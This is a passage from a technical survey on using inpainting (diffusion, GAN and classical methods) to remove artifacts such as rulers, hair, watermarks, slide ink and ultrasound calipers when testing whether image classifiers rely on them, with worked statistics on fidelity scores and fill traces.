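RePaint repeats many of its steps, so it runs its network more than two thousand times to fill one hole. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation in each run by working on a compressed image. An encoder turns the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into a photograph. In Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this kind, the latent has four channels and an eighth of the image's width and height. This reduces a 512 × 512 colour image from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, a factor of 48.

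One common way to inpaint with such a model, which *Blended Latent Diffusion under Attention Control for Real-World Video Editing* (2024) outlines, has four steps:

1. Encode the photograph.
2. Shrink the mask by a factor of eight, so that it matches the latent.
3. Start from noise. At each step, denoise the latent, guided by a text prompt, then replace the cells outside the mask with the photograph's own latent at the same noise level.
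4. Decode the finished latent into an image.

The third step applies RePaint's merge to latent cells instead of pixels. Other models also give the network the visible part of the image as input. The model in *Lazy Diffusion Transformer for Interactive Image Editing* (2024) does this and generates only the patches needed to cover the hole.

Shrinking the mask is difficult for thin artifacts. Each latent cell stands for a block of 8 × 8 pixels, and a vertical hair 2 pixels wide covers only a quarter of each block it crosses. The hair stays in the image if the software treats that cell as known, but if it treats the cell as part of the hole, the model also redraws six columns of real skin. *Efficient Zero-Shot Inpainting with Decoupled Diffusion Guidance* (2025) slightly enlarges the shrunken mask to avoid visible faults at the boundary. Enlarging the mask also helps because the encoder computes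 each cell from an area larger than its own block, so cells just outside the hole can still carry information about the artifact.

The decoder recomputes every pixel and the compression loses some detail, so this method alters the image outside the mask unless compositing restores the original pixels there.

### Restoring and removing

All of these models learn to restore the original image, so if a training mask covers a ruler, the reconstruction loss is lowest when the model redraws the ruler. A removal counterfactual should instead show the skin that would have been there without the ruler. Oh and Kim (2024) argue in *Task-Decoupled Image Inpainting Framework for Class-specific Object Remover* that this conflict is one reason general inpainters often remove objects badly.

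Diffusion models have a form of the same problem because they learn how common rulers are. Suppose 20% of the training images contain a ruler, close to the share Gómez-Martínez's group counted in ISIC-2019, and one ruler in twenty would fit entirely inside the hole. If no part of a ruler is visible outside the hole, the probability that the hole contains one is 0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80), or about 1%. If the mask leaves a tick mark visible, the probability is close to 100%, and a good model will complete the ruler.

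If the inpainter redraws a ruler, the prediction gap shrinks, just as it does when the mask misses one. For example, if the ruler raises a classifier's output by 0.30 on average and the inpainter draws an equally influential ruler in one of every five images, the mean gap will be only 0.24.

The shape of the mask can itself lead an inpainter to draw an object. Oh and Kim trained a "restorer" on images in which masks covered 40–60% of each car. When they placed a car-shaped mask on an image that had never contained a car, the restorer still drew car-like features. An inpainter trained on a clinic's archive, with masks that follow the rulers, could similarly learn to fill long, straight holes with rulers.

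Oh and Kim trained a separate "remover" on images without cars, using car-shaped masks taken from other images. The masks hide only background in these images, so the reconstruction loss rewards the remover for filling them with background. Another loss rewards it for producing features unlike the restorer's, and the discriminator also learns to treat the restorer's output as fake. They report that the remover erases its target class better than general inpainters do.

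The choice of training images is the most useful part of this method for testing a skin classifier, since ruler-shaped masks on ruler-free skin are easy to produce. The loss that pushes the fill away from the restorer's output is riskier, because a model trained this way to remove hairs might also leave out the thin dark lines of a real pigment network.

Shetty, Fritz and Schiele (2018) had met the same problem in *Adversarial Scene Editing*, where they trained a mask generator and an inpainter together. The generated masks covered the objects to be removed, so a reconstruction loss on those images would have taught the inpainter to draw the objects again. They instead trained the inpainter by applying stored masks to other, randomly chosen images. Even an inpainter trained for removal needs a mask somewhat larger than the object. Ground-truth masks that followed the objects closely left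 a silhouette, so an object classifier stopped detecting the object in only 66% of cases. With automatic masks widened by a few pixels, it stopped detecting the object in 75% of cases.

The same group (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) then used this inpainter in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* to test what classifiers rely on. They chose it because it was "directly optimized for removal". They widened the masks by a small factor and excluded objects covering more than 30% of the image, since the inpainter would have had to invent most of the scene. The inpainter had no access to the models under test, so it could not have been trained to change their outputs.

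They removed one object at a time from everyday photographs and compared a classifier's scores for each object. A keyboard classifier, for example, should give a higher score to a desk with a keyboard but no monitor than to a desk with a monitor but no keyboard. In one image, it gave 1.99 to the first and 4.67 to the second. In 34% of cases across all classes, the score with the object itself removed was higher than at least one score with the object still present. This happened in more than 90% of cases for computer mice, although the classifier detected mice well by the usual measure.

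In a second experiment, Shetty and colleagues removed objects from street scenes and other photographs and tested a model that labels every pixel. Removing cars substantially changed how accurately the model outlined roads in 21% of images and sidewalks in 22%. They argue that the inpainting itself was not responsible, because most removals had little effect on most other classes. This is good evidence against a general reaction to filled regions, but not against a more specific effect, such as the fill under a removed car resembling paving. Unedited photographs also suggest that the model relies on cars, since the overlap between predicted and true sidewalk was 0.67 in images with cars and 0.40 in images without. But those images showed different streets, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

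### One photograph, many counterfactuals

GMCNN and LaMa always return the same fill for the same image and mask. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and most versions add more noise at each step, so the fill can differ between runs. The seed, a number that sets the random number generator, determines which fill the model produces. One photograph therefore has many removal counterfactuals, and the prediction gap depends on the seed.

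It therefore makes sense to use several fills. Generate K of them with different seeds, run the classifier on each edited image x′ₖ, and average the outputs:

gap = f(x) − (1/K) Σ f(x′ₖ)

Take a mole with an output of 0.70 when the ruler is present, and five fills:

| Seed | f(x′), ruler removed | Gap | Decision at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.32 | becomes benign |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.26 | becomes benign |
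| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | becomes benign |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.18 | unchanged |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | becomes benign |

The mean gap is 0.28 and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.065, so the standard error of the mean is 0.065/√5 = 0.029. The decision changes for four of the five fills, which is more informative to report than the decision for a single seed. The average has to be over the classifier's outputs, because averaging the five fills into one image would blur them, much like the tan patch that a squared-error loss produces.

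The number of seeds to use depends on which result is reported. Suppose the gaps also vary between images, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the test set has 100 images. The standard error of the signed mean is then 0.016 with one seed per image and 0.015 with ten, so adding images would help more than adding seeds. Extra seeds help the absolute mean more, because differences between fills don't cancel in it. If every image's average gap were zero and the seeds varied as much as in the table, the absolute mean would be about 0.052 with one seed per image and 0.016 after averaging ten seeds.

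The spread between seeds measures only how much the model's fills differ from one another. If every fill is too smooth, or every fill contains part of a ruler, the results will be wrong even though they vary little between seeds.

The model under test can also be random. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects from 210 driving scenes and measured how far a driving model's predicted path moved. The model produces several possible paths for each image, so they averaged these before comparing the original with the edited version. Even so, fewer than 6% of objects kept exactly the same importance rank across three runs. These runs used different seeds for the driving model but the same edited images, so they don't measure how much the ranks would change with different fills.

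### Choosing an inpainter

Researchers often choose an inpainter by looking at its results. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied what a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs relied on. They tried four inpainters with various settings and judged the fills for realism and consistency with the scene. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev, a newer text-guided model, often gave unrealistic or incomplete fills. SDXL, a larger relative of Stable Diffusion, gave photorealistic fills of uneven quality. The researchers chose Stable Diffusion and fixed its seed at 42 for all later experiments.

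When the researchers replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found no seal in 36 of 44 images. They conclude that the detector relies on the animal's shape. In the other eight images, it may have responded to the background, a leftover outline, or a seal that the inpainter had redrawn.

A text prompt doesn't guarantee what the fill will contain. When Aghakishiyeva and colleagues asked for a boat in place of each seal, 24 of the 44 edits removed the seal without adding a boat. They also found visually similar edits with opposite outcomes, one with no detection and another with a detection at 0.45 confidence, just above their threshold of 0.40. Fixing the seed makes such a result repeatable but doesn't show how easily another seed might have reversed it.

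Their ranking of the four inpainters applies to seals on ice, with their prompts and settings, and may not hold for skin. Visual review measures only how realistic a fill looks. In the RePaint experiments, people comparing fills for half-hidden everyday photographs preferred RePaint to LaMa about 59% of the time, yet LaMa's fills were closer to the originals (an LPIPS distance of 0.254 against 0.304). Lugmayr and colleagues consider LPIPS a poor measure for such large holes, since a fill can be realistic without matching the original. That is reasonable for photo editing, but in a classifier test a realistic fill with the wrong content can change the prediction.

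One advantage of visual review is that reviewers can do it before anyone runs the classifier. Someone who compares prediction gaps first may choose the inpainter that gives the most striking result. Repeating the test with a second inpainter shows how much the gap depends on the choice of inpainter.

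## How close the fill comes to what the artifact hid

A prediction gap measures reliance on the artifact only if the fill neither destroys nor invents diagnostic content. This is hard to ensure when surgical ink crosses a lesion's pigment network, a mesh of brown lines. Even if the visible mesh is even, the part under the ink may break up into thick, irregular lines that would point to melanoma. A trained inpainter can draw either version convincingly, though at most one is correct.

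The two kinds of error affect the gap differently. Suppose that among lesions with the same surroundings, 30% have an irregular mesh in the hidden part, and that an irregular mesh raises the classifier's output by 0.20. One inpainter always draws an even mesh. Another draws an irregular mesh in a random 30% of its fills, matching the true frequency.

| Inpainter | Irregular mesh destroyed | Irregular mesh invented | Mean of f(x∗) − f(x′) | Mean absolute value |
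|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always even | 30% of images | 0% | +0.06 | 0.060 |
| Irregular in 30% of fills | 21% | 21% | 0 | 0.084 |

The first inpainter makes fewer errors, but they all have the same sign and add 0.06 to the signed mean gap. The second is wrong in 42% of images, though its errors cancel in the signed mean. Averaging over many seeds leaves the absolute mean at 0.084, because generating more fills can't show which mesh the ink covers.

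Inpainting can reliably restore what an artifact hid only where the surrounding image determines the missing content, which is not the case under a broad band of ink on a lesion.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can check a fill by adding an artifact to a photograph that has none, removing it by inpainting, and comparing the result with the original, which takes the place of the true photograph x∗.

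Researchers can compare the fill with the original pixels, or they can run the classifier on all three versions of the image. Suppose it returns 0.40 for the clean image, 0.70 with an added ruler and 0.46 after removal. The prediction gap between the last two is 0.24, which is the sum of the reliance on the ruler (0.30) and the editing effect (−0.06). This method measures both parts directly, but the −0.06 could include both the loss of a diagnostic sign and a reaction to the fill. Most published known-answer tests of inpainting methods compare only the pixels.

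An added artifact is usually easier to remove than a real one, because the researchers know exactly which pixels they changed and a pasted ruler casts no shadow. The clean photographs may also show different kinds of lesions from the ones that clinicians chose to measure or mark.

### What the fidelity scores measure

Three scores are common. The mean squared error, MSE, averages the squared difference between two images I and K over all n pixels:

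MSE = (1/n) Σ (Iᵢ − Kᵢ)²

The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB). For brightness values from 0 to 255,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR is better, and halving the MSE adds 3 dB. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small matching windows p and q from the two images:

SSIM = (2μₚμ_q + c₁)(2σₚ_q + c₂) / [(μₚ² + μ_q² + c₁)(σₚ² + σ_q² + c₂)]

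Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² its variance and σₚ_q the covariance between the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the ratio stable in dark or uniform areas. SSIM is 1 for identical windows, and an image's score is the average over its windows.

Scoring the whole image makes a small fill look more accurate than it is, because the pixels outside the mask match perfectly and still count. Suppose the mask covers 2% of the image and the fill is typically wrong by 20 brightness levels. The MSE inside the mask is 400, which gives a PSNR of 22 dB. Over the whole image, the same fill has an MSE of only 8 and a PSNR of 39 dB. Scoring only the masked pixels avoids this problem.

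A blurred fill also scores better than realistic detail in the wrong place. In the earlier example, the hidden pigment network has brown lines (brightness 100) on 40% of its pixels and lighter gaps (180) on the rest. An even tan patch of brightness 148, with no network at all, has an MSE of 1,536. A sharp network with the same share of lines, but in positions unrelated to the real ones, has an MSE of 3,072, so its PSNR is 3 dB lower. SSIM is close to zero for both, at about 0.04 for the patch and 0.02 for the misplaced network.

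Which fill is better for a classifier test depends on what the classifier uses. The misplaced network is a far better substitute than the tan patch if the classifier responds to whether a network is present, but neither is adequate if it responds to the exact shape of the lines. A fidelity score doesn't measure what the classifier uses, so it is a poor replacement for running the classifier on the clean original and the restored copy.

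### Benchmarks for hair and rulers

Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues built their Skin_Hair benchmark from 77 hair-free photographs. They cut real hairs out of other dermoscopic images by hand, placed them on the clean skin in 84 arrangements, and made light, brown and dark versions of each, for a total of 252 images. They compared two neural networks, R-MNet and Hair SinGAN, with the classical methods. R-MNet changes only the masked pixels, and they trained it on hairless photographs with hair-shaped masks. Hair SinGAN trains on the hair-free parts of the single photograph it repairs.

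| Method | MSE (lower is better) | PSNR, dB | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes | 7.380 | 40.305 | 0.959 |
| Telea | 7.114 | 40.558 | 0.959 |
| Hair SinGAN | 53.735 | 34.489 | 0.881 |
| R-MNet | 23.743 | 40.655 | 0.960 |

Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues recommend R-MNet for preparing dermoscopic images. It had the best SSIM, 0.960, but two methods that need no training scored only 0.001 lower, so its lead is a weak reason to prefer it. R-MNet's MSE was also more than three times that of the two methods.

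R-MNet has a much worse MSE but a slightly better PSNR, even though PSNR is calculated from MSE. This is probably because each score is an average over images. Suppose one method has an MSE of 7 on each of ten images, while another has an MSE of 4 on nine of them and 200 on the tenth. The second method's average MSE is 23.6, more than three times as high, but its average PSNR is better, at 40.4 dB against 39.7 dB. R-MNet may similarly have done a little better on most images and failed badly on a few. Those few could produce large, misleading gaps in a classifier test.

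The SSIM of 0.960 also covers the whole image. If the hairs touched 10% of the windows and all the others matched perfectly, the average in the windows with hair would be only 0.60. The benchmark's 252 images come from 77 photographs. R-MNet trained on 170 of the images and was tested on the other 82, so unless the split kept all versions of each photograph together, some of the skin in the test images also appeared in the training images.

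Hair SinGAN scored worst on all three measures, yet Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues found its fills the hardest to distinguish from real skin by eye. Someone who picked a method by how plausible its fills looked would therefore choose the one furthest from the hidden pixels. They also found that fills got worse as the amount of hair increased, and that hair over the lesion, which is the most likely to cover something diagnostic, was the hardest to replace.

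Most datasets with a known answer include hair as the only artifact. *OASIS*, a 2026 paper by Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, lists four that add artificial hair to patients' photographs, with between 252 and 1,064 images each. Their simulator produces rulers, calibration charts, dark frames and visible blood vessels as well as hair. It builds a three-dimensional model of skin with a lesion, then renders it with and without the artifact. Unlike a hair pasted onto a finished photograph, the artifact is part of the scene before rendering, so it interacts with the same light as the skin.

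Sizikova and colleagues generated 48,642 images with masks. They used some of them to compare Telea's method with Navier-Stokes on dark corners of three sizes, and reported the mean and standard deviation of PSNR across images.

| Size of the dark corners | Telea, dB | Navier-Stokes, dB |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 32.46 ± 3.48 | 32.06 ± 3.32 |
| Small | 31.02 ± 3.36 | 30.70 ± 3.30 |
| Medium | 28.80 ± 3.21 | 28.47 ± 3.15 |

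Telea's method scored 0.3 to 0.4 dB higher than the other method at every size, but this gap was far smaller than the variation between images. PSNR fell by about 3.6 dB for both methods from tiny to medium corners. If the scores cover the whole image, a mask with 2.3 times the area would cause that drop even with the same error per filled pixel, so the drop doesn't show that larger holes are harder to fill.

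Sizikova and colleagues also used pairs of simulated images to train a diffusion model that edits photographs on instruction. In patients' photographs, the model removed hair, dark frames and blood vessels well but struggled with rulers and calibration charts. They suspect that the simulated rulers and charts looked too different from real ones. Using the model to test whether a classifier relies on rulers would therefore mean removing one of the two artifacts it handles worst.

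The simulator also leaves out the hardest cases, because it places rulers and charts near the edges of the image, where they won't cover the lesion, and adds them only when the lesion is small. The simulated lesions do not represent particular diseases. Sizikova and colleagues did not test diagnosis because a simulated lesion has no biopsy result. Their images can show whether a fill matches the hidden pixels, but not whether it preserved a sign of melanoma.

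### Watermarks

A ruler hides the skin completely, while a translucent watermark lets part of the image through. At each pixel, the marked image x mixes the watermark w with the background b:

x = aw + (1 − a)b

The opacity a runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). If w and a are known, the background follows from the equation:

b = (x − aw) / (1 − a)

Suppose a white watermark (w = 255) with an opacity of 0.6 covers a pixel of brightness 120. The marked pixel has a value of 0.6 × 255 + 0.4 × 120 = 201, and solving for the original brightness gives (201 − 153) / 0.4 = 120. Because the original brightness can be calculated, this is recovery rather than inpainting.

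Dividing by 1 − a magnifies errors. If compression changes the marked pixel from 201 to 203, the recovered value is 125, so an error of 2 levels becomes an error of 5. An opacity of 0.6 multiplies any noise added after the watermark by 1/0.4 = 2.5, and at an opacity of 0.9 the factor is 10. Camera noise was part of the background before the watermark was added, so it returns at its original strength. At an opacity of 1, the divisor is zero, so the background can't be recovered this way and inpainting is the only option.

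In practice, w and a are unknown. In *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks*, Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues (2017) estimated them from collections of photographs with the same mark. Only the watermark's edges fall in the same place in every image, so taking the median change in brightness at each pixel across the collection leaves mainly the watermark. An optimisation over 50 of the images then separates the watermark's colour from its opacity and recovers the photographs. They found that a few hundred images are enough.

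The estimates have to be very accurate. According to Dekel and colleagues, even an error of 2 brightness levels in the watermark can leave visible marks. In the example above, an opacity estimate of 0.61 instead of 0.60 would lower the recovered pixel by about 3.5 levels. Because this error follows the outline of the watermark, it could leave a faint copy of the artifact in the removal counterfactual.

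Dekel and colleagues added two watermarks of their own to 1,000 clean photographs so they could compare their results with the originals. Their full method reached a PSNR of 36.2 dB for one watermark and 32.7 dB for the other, while applying the equation directly with their first estimates gave 30.9 and 30.7 dB. They also scored each image by the 95th percentile of its structural error, so that a bad patch would count even when most of the image was perfect. The watermarks they found on four stock-photo sites had opacities between 0.17 and 0.45, so removing them would multiply any noise added after watermarking by only 1.2 to 1.8.

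Tests of whether classifiers rely on watermarks have mostly used simpler edits than inpainting. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied a neural network and an older classifier that uses Fisher vectors (statistics of small image patches). Both were trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which about a fifth of the horse images have a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the older classifier's horse score fell substantially, while the neural network's hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from car to horse.

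This evidence is convincing and barely depends on the quality of the edit. The tag sits in a corner, away from the horse, so removing it destroys little of what identifies the horse. The neural network still classified the edited images as horses, which supports this. Adding the tag to the car produced the opposite change and required no inpainting.

A watermark can affect a classifier only if it is in the image the classifier receives. ImageNet photographs of cartons often have Chinese watermarks, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, a widely used network, relies on them to recognise cartons. Many of these photographs also have a web address or timestamp in the bottom-right corner, but VGG16 is unlikely to use those because the usual image preparation crops out that corner.

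Adding watermarks to clean images avoids the need for a fill. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) placed random strings of seven characters on 998 ImageNet photographs and tested 20 networks. For each output class, they measured how well its score separated the marked images from the clean ones. Chinese characters affected "carton", but also "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", and in GoogLeNet they affected up to 285 of the 1,000 classes. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals mainly raised the scores of classes where writing is expected, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

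*SwordBench* (2026) added watermarks that spelled out the names of other classes. It found that some of these watermarks significantly lowered accuracy in some networks, but the DINOv2 network lost no accuracy.

Adding a watermark to a clean image shows how a classifier responds to a new mark. It doesn't show how much an existing watermark contributed to the prediction for a particular archive photograph, where the mark may lie across the object and interact with it. Removing the existing mark and comparing the predictions could show this. The removal method can first be checked on images with an added mark, because the original pixels under the mark are known. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) had suitable images in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. They added a copyright-like tag at a known location to photographs of faces, so that it correlated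 with smiling. They were comparing methods that edit an image until the classifier changes its answer. They scored these methods on properties such as which feature the edit changed, but did not compare the pixels under a removed tag with the original face.

### Pen ink on tissue slides

Pathologists often outline a tumour with a marker pen on the glass slide. The ink covers the tumour's edge, one of the most informative parts of the tissue. Venkatesh, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of Marker Occluded Hematoxylin and Eosin Stained Whole Slide Histology Images*, found ink on 305 of 1,100 scanned slides of melanoma tissue. On 170 of those, the ink was too dense to see the tissue underneath.

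They had no pairs of inked and clean scans, so they used CycleGAN, which learns from two unpaired sets of images. One network turns an inked patch into a clean one, and a discriminator compares its output with real clean patches. A second network is trained to reconstruct the inked patch from the cleaned one, which makes the first less likely to discard tissue that is visible through the ink. This doesn't help with tissue under opaque ink, because the original patch contains no information about it.

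Cell-counting software then detected between 54,197 and 94,668 more nuclei on each of the five test slides. On one slide, the count rose from 385,314 to 461,880. Venkatesh and colleagues call these additional nuclei "revived", but the count alone doesn't show that they are real, because the software counts anything that looks enough like a nucleus and the network is trained to produce tissue that looks real.

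In one of three checks on the restored patches, an image-quality specialist judged 50 restored and 50 untouched patches without knowing which were which. The specialist accepted 35 of the restored patches (70%) and 30 of the untouched ones (60%) as clean. That is 45 correct answers out of 100, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that the restored tissue is plausible, but the specialist never saw the tissue under the ink, so the test didn't measure how closely the restoration matches it.

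Venkatesh and colleagues trained a separate neural network to distinguish inked patches from clean ones, and it classified 97% of restored patches as clean. Given that training, the result mainly shows that the ink was gone. The network would probably classify patches with invented tissue as clean just as often.

The third check, the correlation between the edges in each patch before and after restoration, is the most relevant to whether the nuclei are real. It averaged 0.93 for translucent ink, so the restored nuclei there mostly follow outlines that were already visible. For opaque ink it averaged 0.61, and the paper explains that the network "adds random texture" where it has nothing to work from. The training images included patches of empty background to discourage the network from generating tissue under opaque ink, but this did not fully work.

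Most of the nuclei recovered from under translucent ink are therefore probably real, but those recovered from under opaque ink, which was on one of the five test slides, are unverified. Checking the nuclei would not be hard, because the ink is on the glass. A laboratory could scan a slide, wipe it clean, scan it again and compare the nuclei one by one.

A tumour classifier could respond strongly to an invented cluster of nuclei, or to the loss of a real one. If the original ink was opaque, the classifier never saw the tissue beneath it, so the gap would include the whole effect of the invented nuclei, which would look like reliance on ink. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest detecting such regions automatically by their low edge correlation. A classifier test could use the same signal to exclude them.

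### Text and calipers on fetal ultrasound

In late pregnancy, clinicians estimate a fetus's weight from ultrasound images of its head, abdomen and thigh bone. They mark each structure with calipers, a pair of small crosses joined by a line, and often add text. Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues point out in *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (2023) that these marks sit on the most relevant part of the image. Calipers on a thigh bone therefore can't be cropped out the way a ruler beside a mole can.

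The arrangement of the calipers also reveals which structure the image shows, an obvious shortcut for a network that sorts the images into head, abdomen, thigh bone and other. Mikolaj and colleagues trained such a network on marked images. It correctly classified 97.0% of new marked images, but only 85.6% of unmarked images from the same database. The unmarked images were of lower quality, which may explain part of the difference.

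They then removed the marks from the training images in six ways, retrained the network each time, and tested it on unmarked images. The external images come from another country.

| Removal method | Accuracy, same database | Accuracy, external images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Bilinear interpolation | 93.7% | 80.3% |
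| Fast marching (Telea) | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| GAN (adversarial network) | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| U-Net (feed-forward network) | 93.8% | 79.4% |

All six methods improved accuracy on the same database, and none made a significant difference on the external images. These results are useful for training, but they are weak evidence of how closely a fill matches the hidden anatomy, because a black box brought most of the improvement even though it restores no anatomy and shows where the marks were. The U-Net also could not learn to recover hidden anatomy from its training, because Mikolaj and colleagues gave it images filled by bilinear interpolation as the correct answers.

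In a second experiment, 23% of the training images had no marks. Removing the marks from the others lowered accuracy on the external images with every method, from 84.7% to between 80.9% and 83.1%, although the drop was statistically significant only for black boxes and the U-Net. The fills may have destroyed useful anatomy, or the network may have learned something from their appearance, and accuracy after retraining is not enough to tell which.

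The fill must match the hidden anatomy more closely when an inpainted image is used to test a classifier than when it is used to train one. For example, calipers mark the ends of the thigh bone, which show its length. If the fill blurs those ends, the network's confidence that the image shows a thigh bone may drop. The test would then count this drop as an effect of removing the calipers and overstate how much the network relies on them.

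The database has plenty of unmarked images, so a known-answer test is straightforward, but the position of the added marks matters. Mikolaj and colleagues scattered marks at random over filled images to train the GAN. Random marks often fall on tissue that is easy to continue from its surroundings. Measuring the damage that removal does to real images would require placing the calipers where a clinician would, at the ends of the bone.

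## How filled regions differ statistically from real skin and tissue

Even when an inpainter correctly replaces a ruler with the plain skin it hid, the fill can differ from a photograph of that skin. It may be too smooth, for example, or slightly too pink. The statistical marks that inpainting leaves are called traces. Traces inside the mask matter if the classifier reacts to them. Some methods also leave traces outside the mask, including on the lesion, which violates the assumption that the rest of the image stays the same.

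### Why averaging removes grain

A camera sensor adds a small random error to every pixel, so even a photograph of uniform skin has grain. Suppose these errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 4 brightness levels. If a method fills a pixel with the mean of eight known neighbours, their errors partly cancel. The filled pixel's error then has a standard deviation of 4/√8 ≈ 1.4, so a region filled this way has about a third of the grain of the skin around it.

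DullRazor's interpolation between two pixels removes less noise. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a standard deviation of 4 levels falls to 4 × √(4/9 + 1/9) = 3.0. Its final step, the median of a 5 × 5 block, would reduce this to about 1 if the 25 pixels were independent. Telea's method can increase the noise at the edge of the hole, because it extends the slope of the brightness as well as its value, and the slope is noisy too. In the worked example of his formula, noise of 4 levels in the known pixels would give the first filled pixel a standard deviation of 6.2. The same errors carry over into the pixels behind it, so the noise tends to form streaks.

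A network trained on squared error also removes grain, for the same reason that it fills a pigment network with an even tan patch. It predicts the conditional mean, the average of all the values the hidden pixel could have, given what the network can see. Write x for the pixel and z for the visible information. The variance of real skin then splits into two parts:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

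The variance of real skin is the sum of a part that the network can predict from z and a part that it cannot. If the predictable shading has a standard deviation of 3 and the unpredictable sensor noise has one of 4, real skin has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25, or a standard deviation of 5. The fill keeps only the predictable shading, so its standard deviation is 3.

Adversarial and diffusion models can avoid this loss because they generate one possible value instead of the average. In *Ideal Observer Computation by Use of Markov-Chain Monte Carlo*, whole brain scans generated by an adversarial network had almost the same power spectrum as real ones. But using one of these types of model doesn't guarantee a realistic fill. *Med-cDiff* compared fills for MRI scans and found that one adversarial network drew unrealistic patterns and another left blurry patches, while four trainees found a diffusion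 model's fills hard to tell from real tissue.

Averaging can also happen after the model finishes. Many inpainters accept only small images, so software cuts a large image into overlapping tiles, fills each one and merges them. In *Impact of Gaussian feathering on diagnostic metrics in tile-based micro-CT sinogram infilling*, Wiegmann and Ford (2026) compared two ways of merging tiles in the raw data of an X-ray scanner. One averages the tiles where they overlap, and the other takes each pixel from the nearest tile. If two tiles have equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Wiegmann and Ford found that averaging reduced the variance by 19.6% in the middle of an overlap, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61.

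Averaging fills lowered the noise power in the reconstructed scans by up to 13.8%. The scans looked the same with and without averaging, and their SSIM differed by only 0.009. Common fidelity scores can therefore miss a loss of noise that shows up when the noise is measured directly. The experiment used one inpainter and one test object, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but the formula applies to any averaging of fills that are not identical.

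### Measuring the traces

The power spectrum shows how much of an image's variation occurs at each scale. A Fourier transform F splits the image x into waves, and the power at spatial frequency ω is the average squared strength of that wave:

S(ω) = E[|F[x](ω)|²]

Broad shading has low frequencies, while fine lines and grain have high ones. The highest frequency along a row of pixels is 0.5 cycles per pixel, at which pixels alternate between light and dark. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the same power at every frequency.

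Averaging neighbouring pixels weakens high frequencies the most. If each pixel becomes the mean of itself and the pixel to its right, the power at horizontal frequency f is multiplied by cos²(πf). About 98% of the power remains at 0.05 cycles per pixel, 50% at 0.25 and none at 0.5. Merging tiles instead averages two versions of the same pixel, which Wiegmann and Ford found lowered the power over a broad range of frequencies.

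Measuring sensor noise requires areas where little else varies. *Method for simulating dose reduction in digital mammography using the Anscombe transformation* computes the variance in squares of 64 × 64 pixels. *Efficient low‐dose CT image enhancement using MobileMamba‐UNet with wavelet‐enhanced long‐range modeling* takes squares of the same size from uniform parts of a scan, subtracts a smooth curved surface to remove the shading, and computes the power spectrum of what is left. Comparing this spectrum inside and outside a mask would show whether the grain of the fill matches that of the real image. A hair is too narrow for such squares, but the noise can be estimated from differences between neighbouring pixels along the hair. If the noise is independent between pixels, the standard deviation of these differences is √2 times that of the noise.

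The areas inside and outside the filled region must show similar skin, or a difference in texture will look like a difference in noise. *Enhanced Wavelet Scattering Network for image inpainting detection* (2024) therefore divides the image by colour and texture before comparing noise levels. *Wavelet based inpainting detection* (2024) split everyday photographs into details of different sizes and directions, then estimated the noise. The estimates were roughly a quarter to a half lower inside the filled region than outside it.

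JPEG compression leaves a second kind of pattern. It divides the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and rounds off the detail in each, which produces small jumps in pixel value at the block borders. Inpainted pixels have no such jumps until someone saves the edited image as a JPEG. One can measure the pattern by dividing the average jump across block borders by the average jump between neighbouring pixels within blocks, once inside the mask and once outside it.

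Texture depends on both how much brightness values vary and how they are arranged. A co-occurrence matrix counts how often each pair of brightness values appears side by side, so two regions with the same mean and variance can have different matrices. Colour drift can be measured more simply by comparing the mean and standard deviation of the red, green and blue channels in the fill with those in a ring of skin around it.

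Colours can also change outside the mask. *Artifact Restoration in Histology Images with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (He, He and colleagues, 2023) describes how CycleGAN can change the stain colour in tissue that had no artifact. Venkatesh's group used this type of network to remove pen ink. In a test of an ink classifier, such a change would affect the whole image.

The last trace is the seam where the fill meets the original pixels. *Two approaches to inpainting microstructure with deep convolutional generative adversarial networks* (2022) measures it on images of materials. It takes the squared differences between pixels on either side of the mask's edge and compares them with the differences between neighbours throughout the original image, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether both sets have the same distribution. A hole filled with zeros had a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸⁴, but even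 an untouched border had a p-value of 0.017, which would count as a seam at the usual threshold of 0.05. The pixels along one outline are not a typical sample of the whole image, so a fairer comparison for skin would place the same outline on several clear areas of the same photograph.

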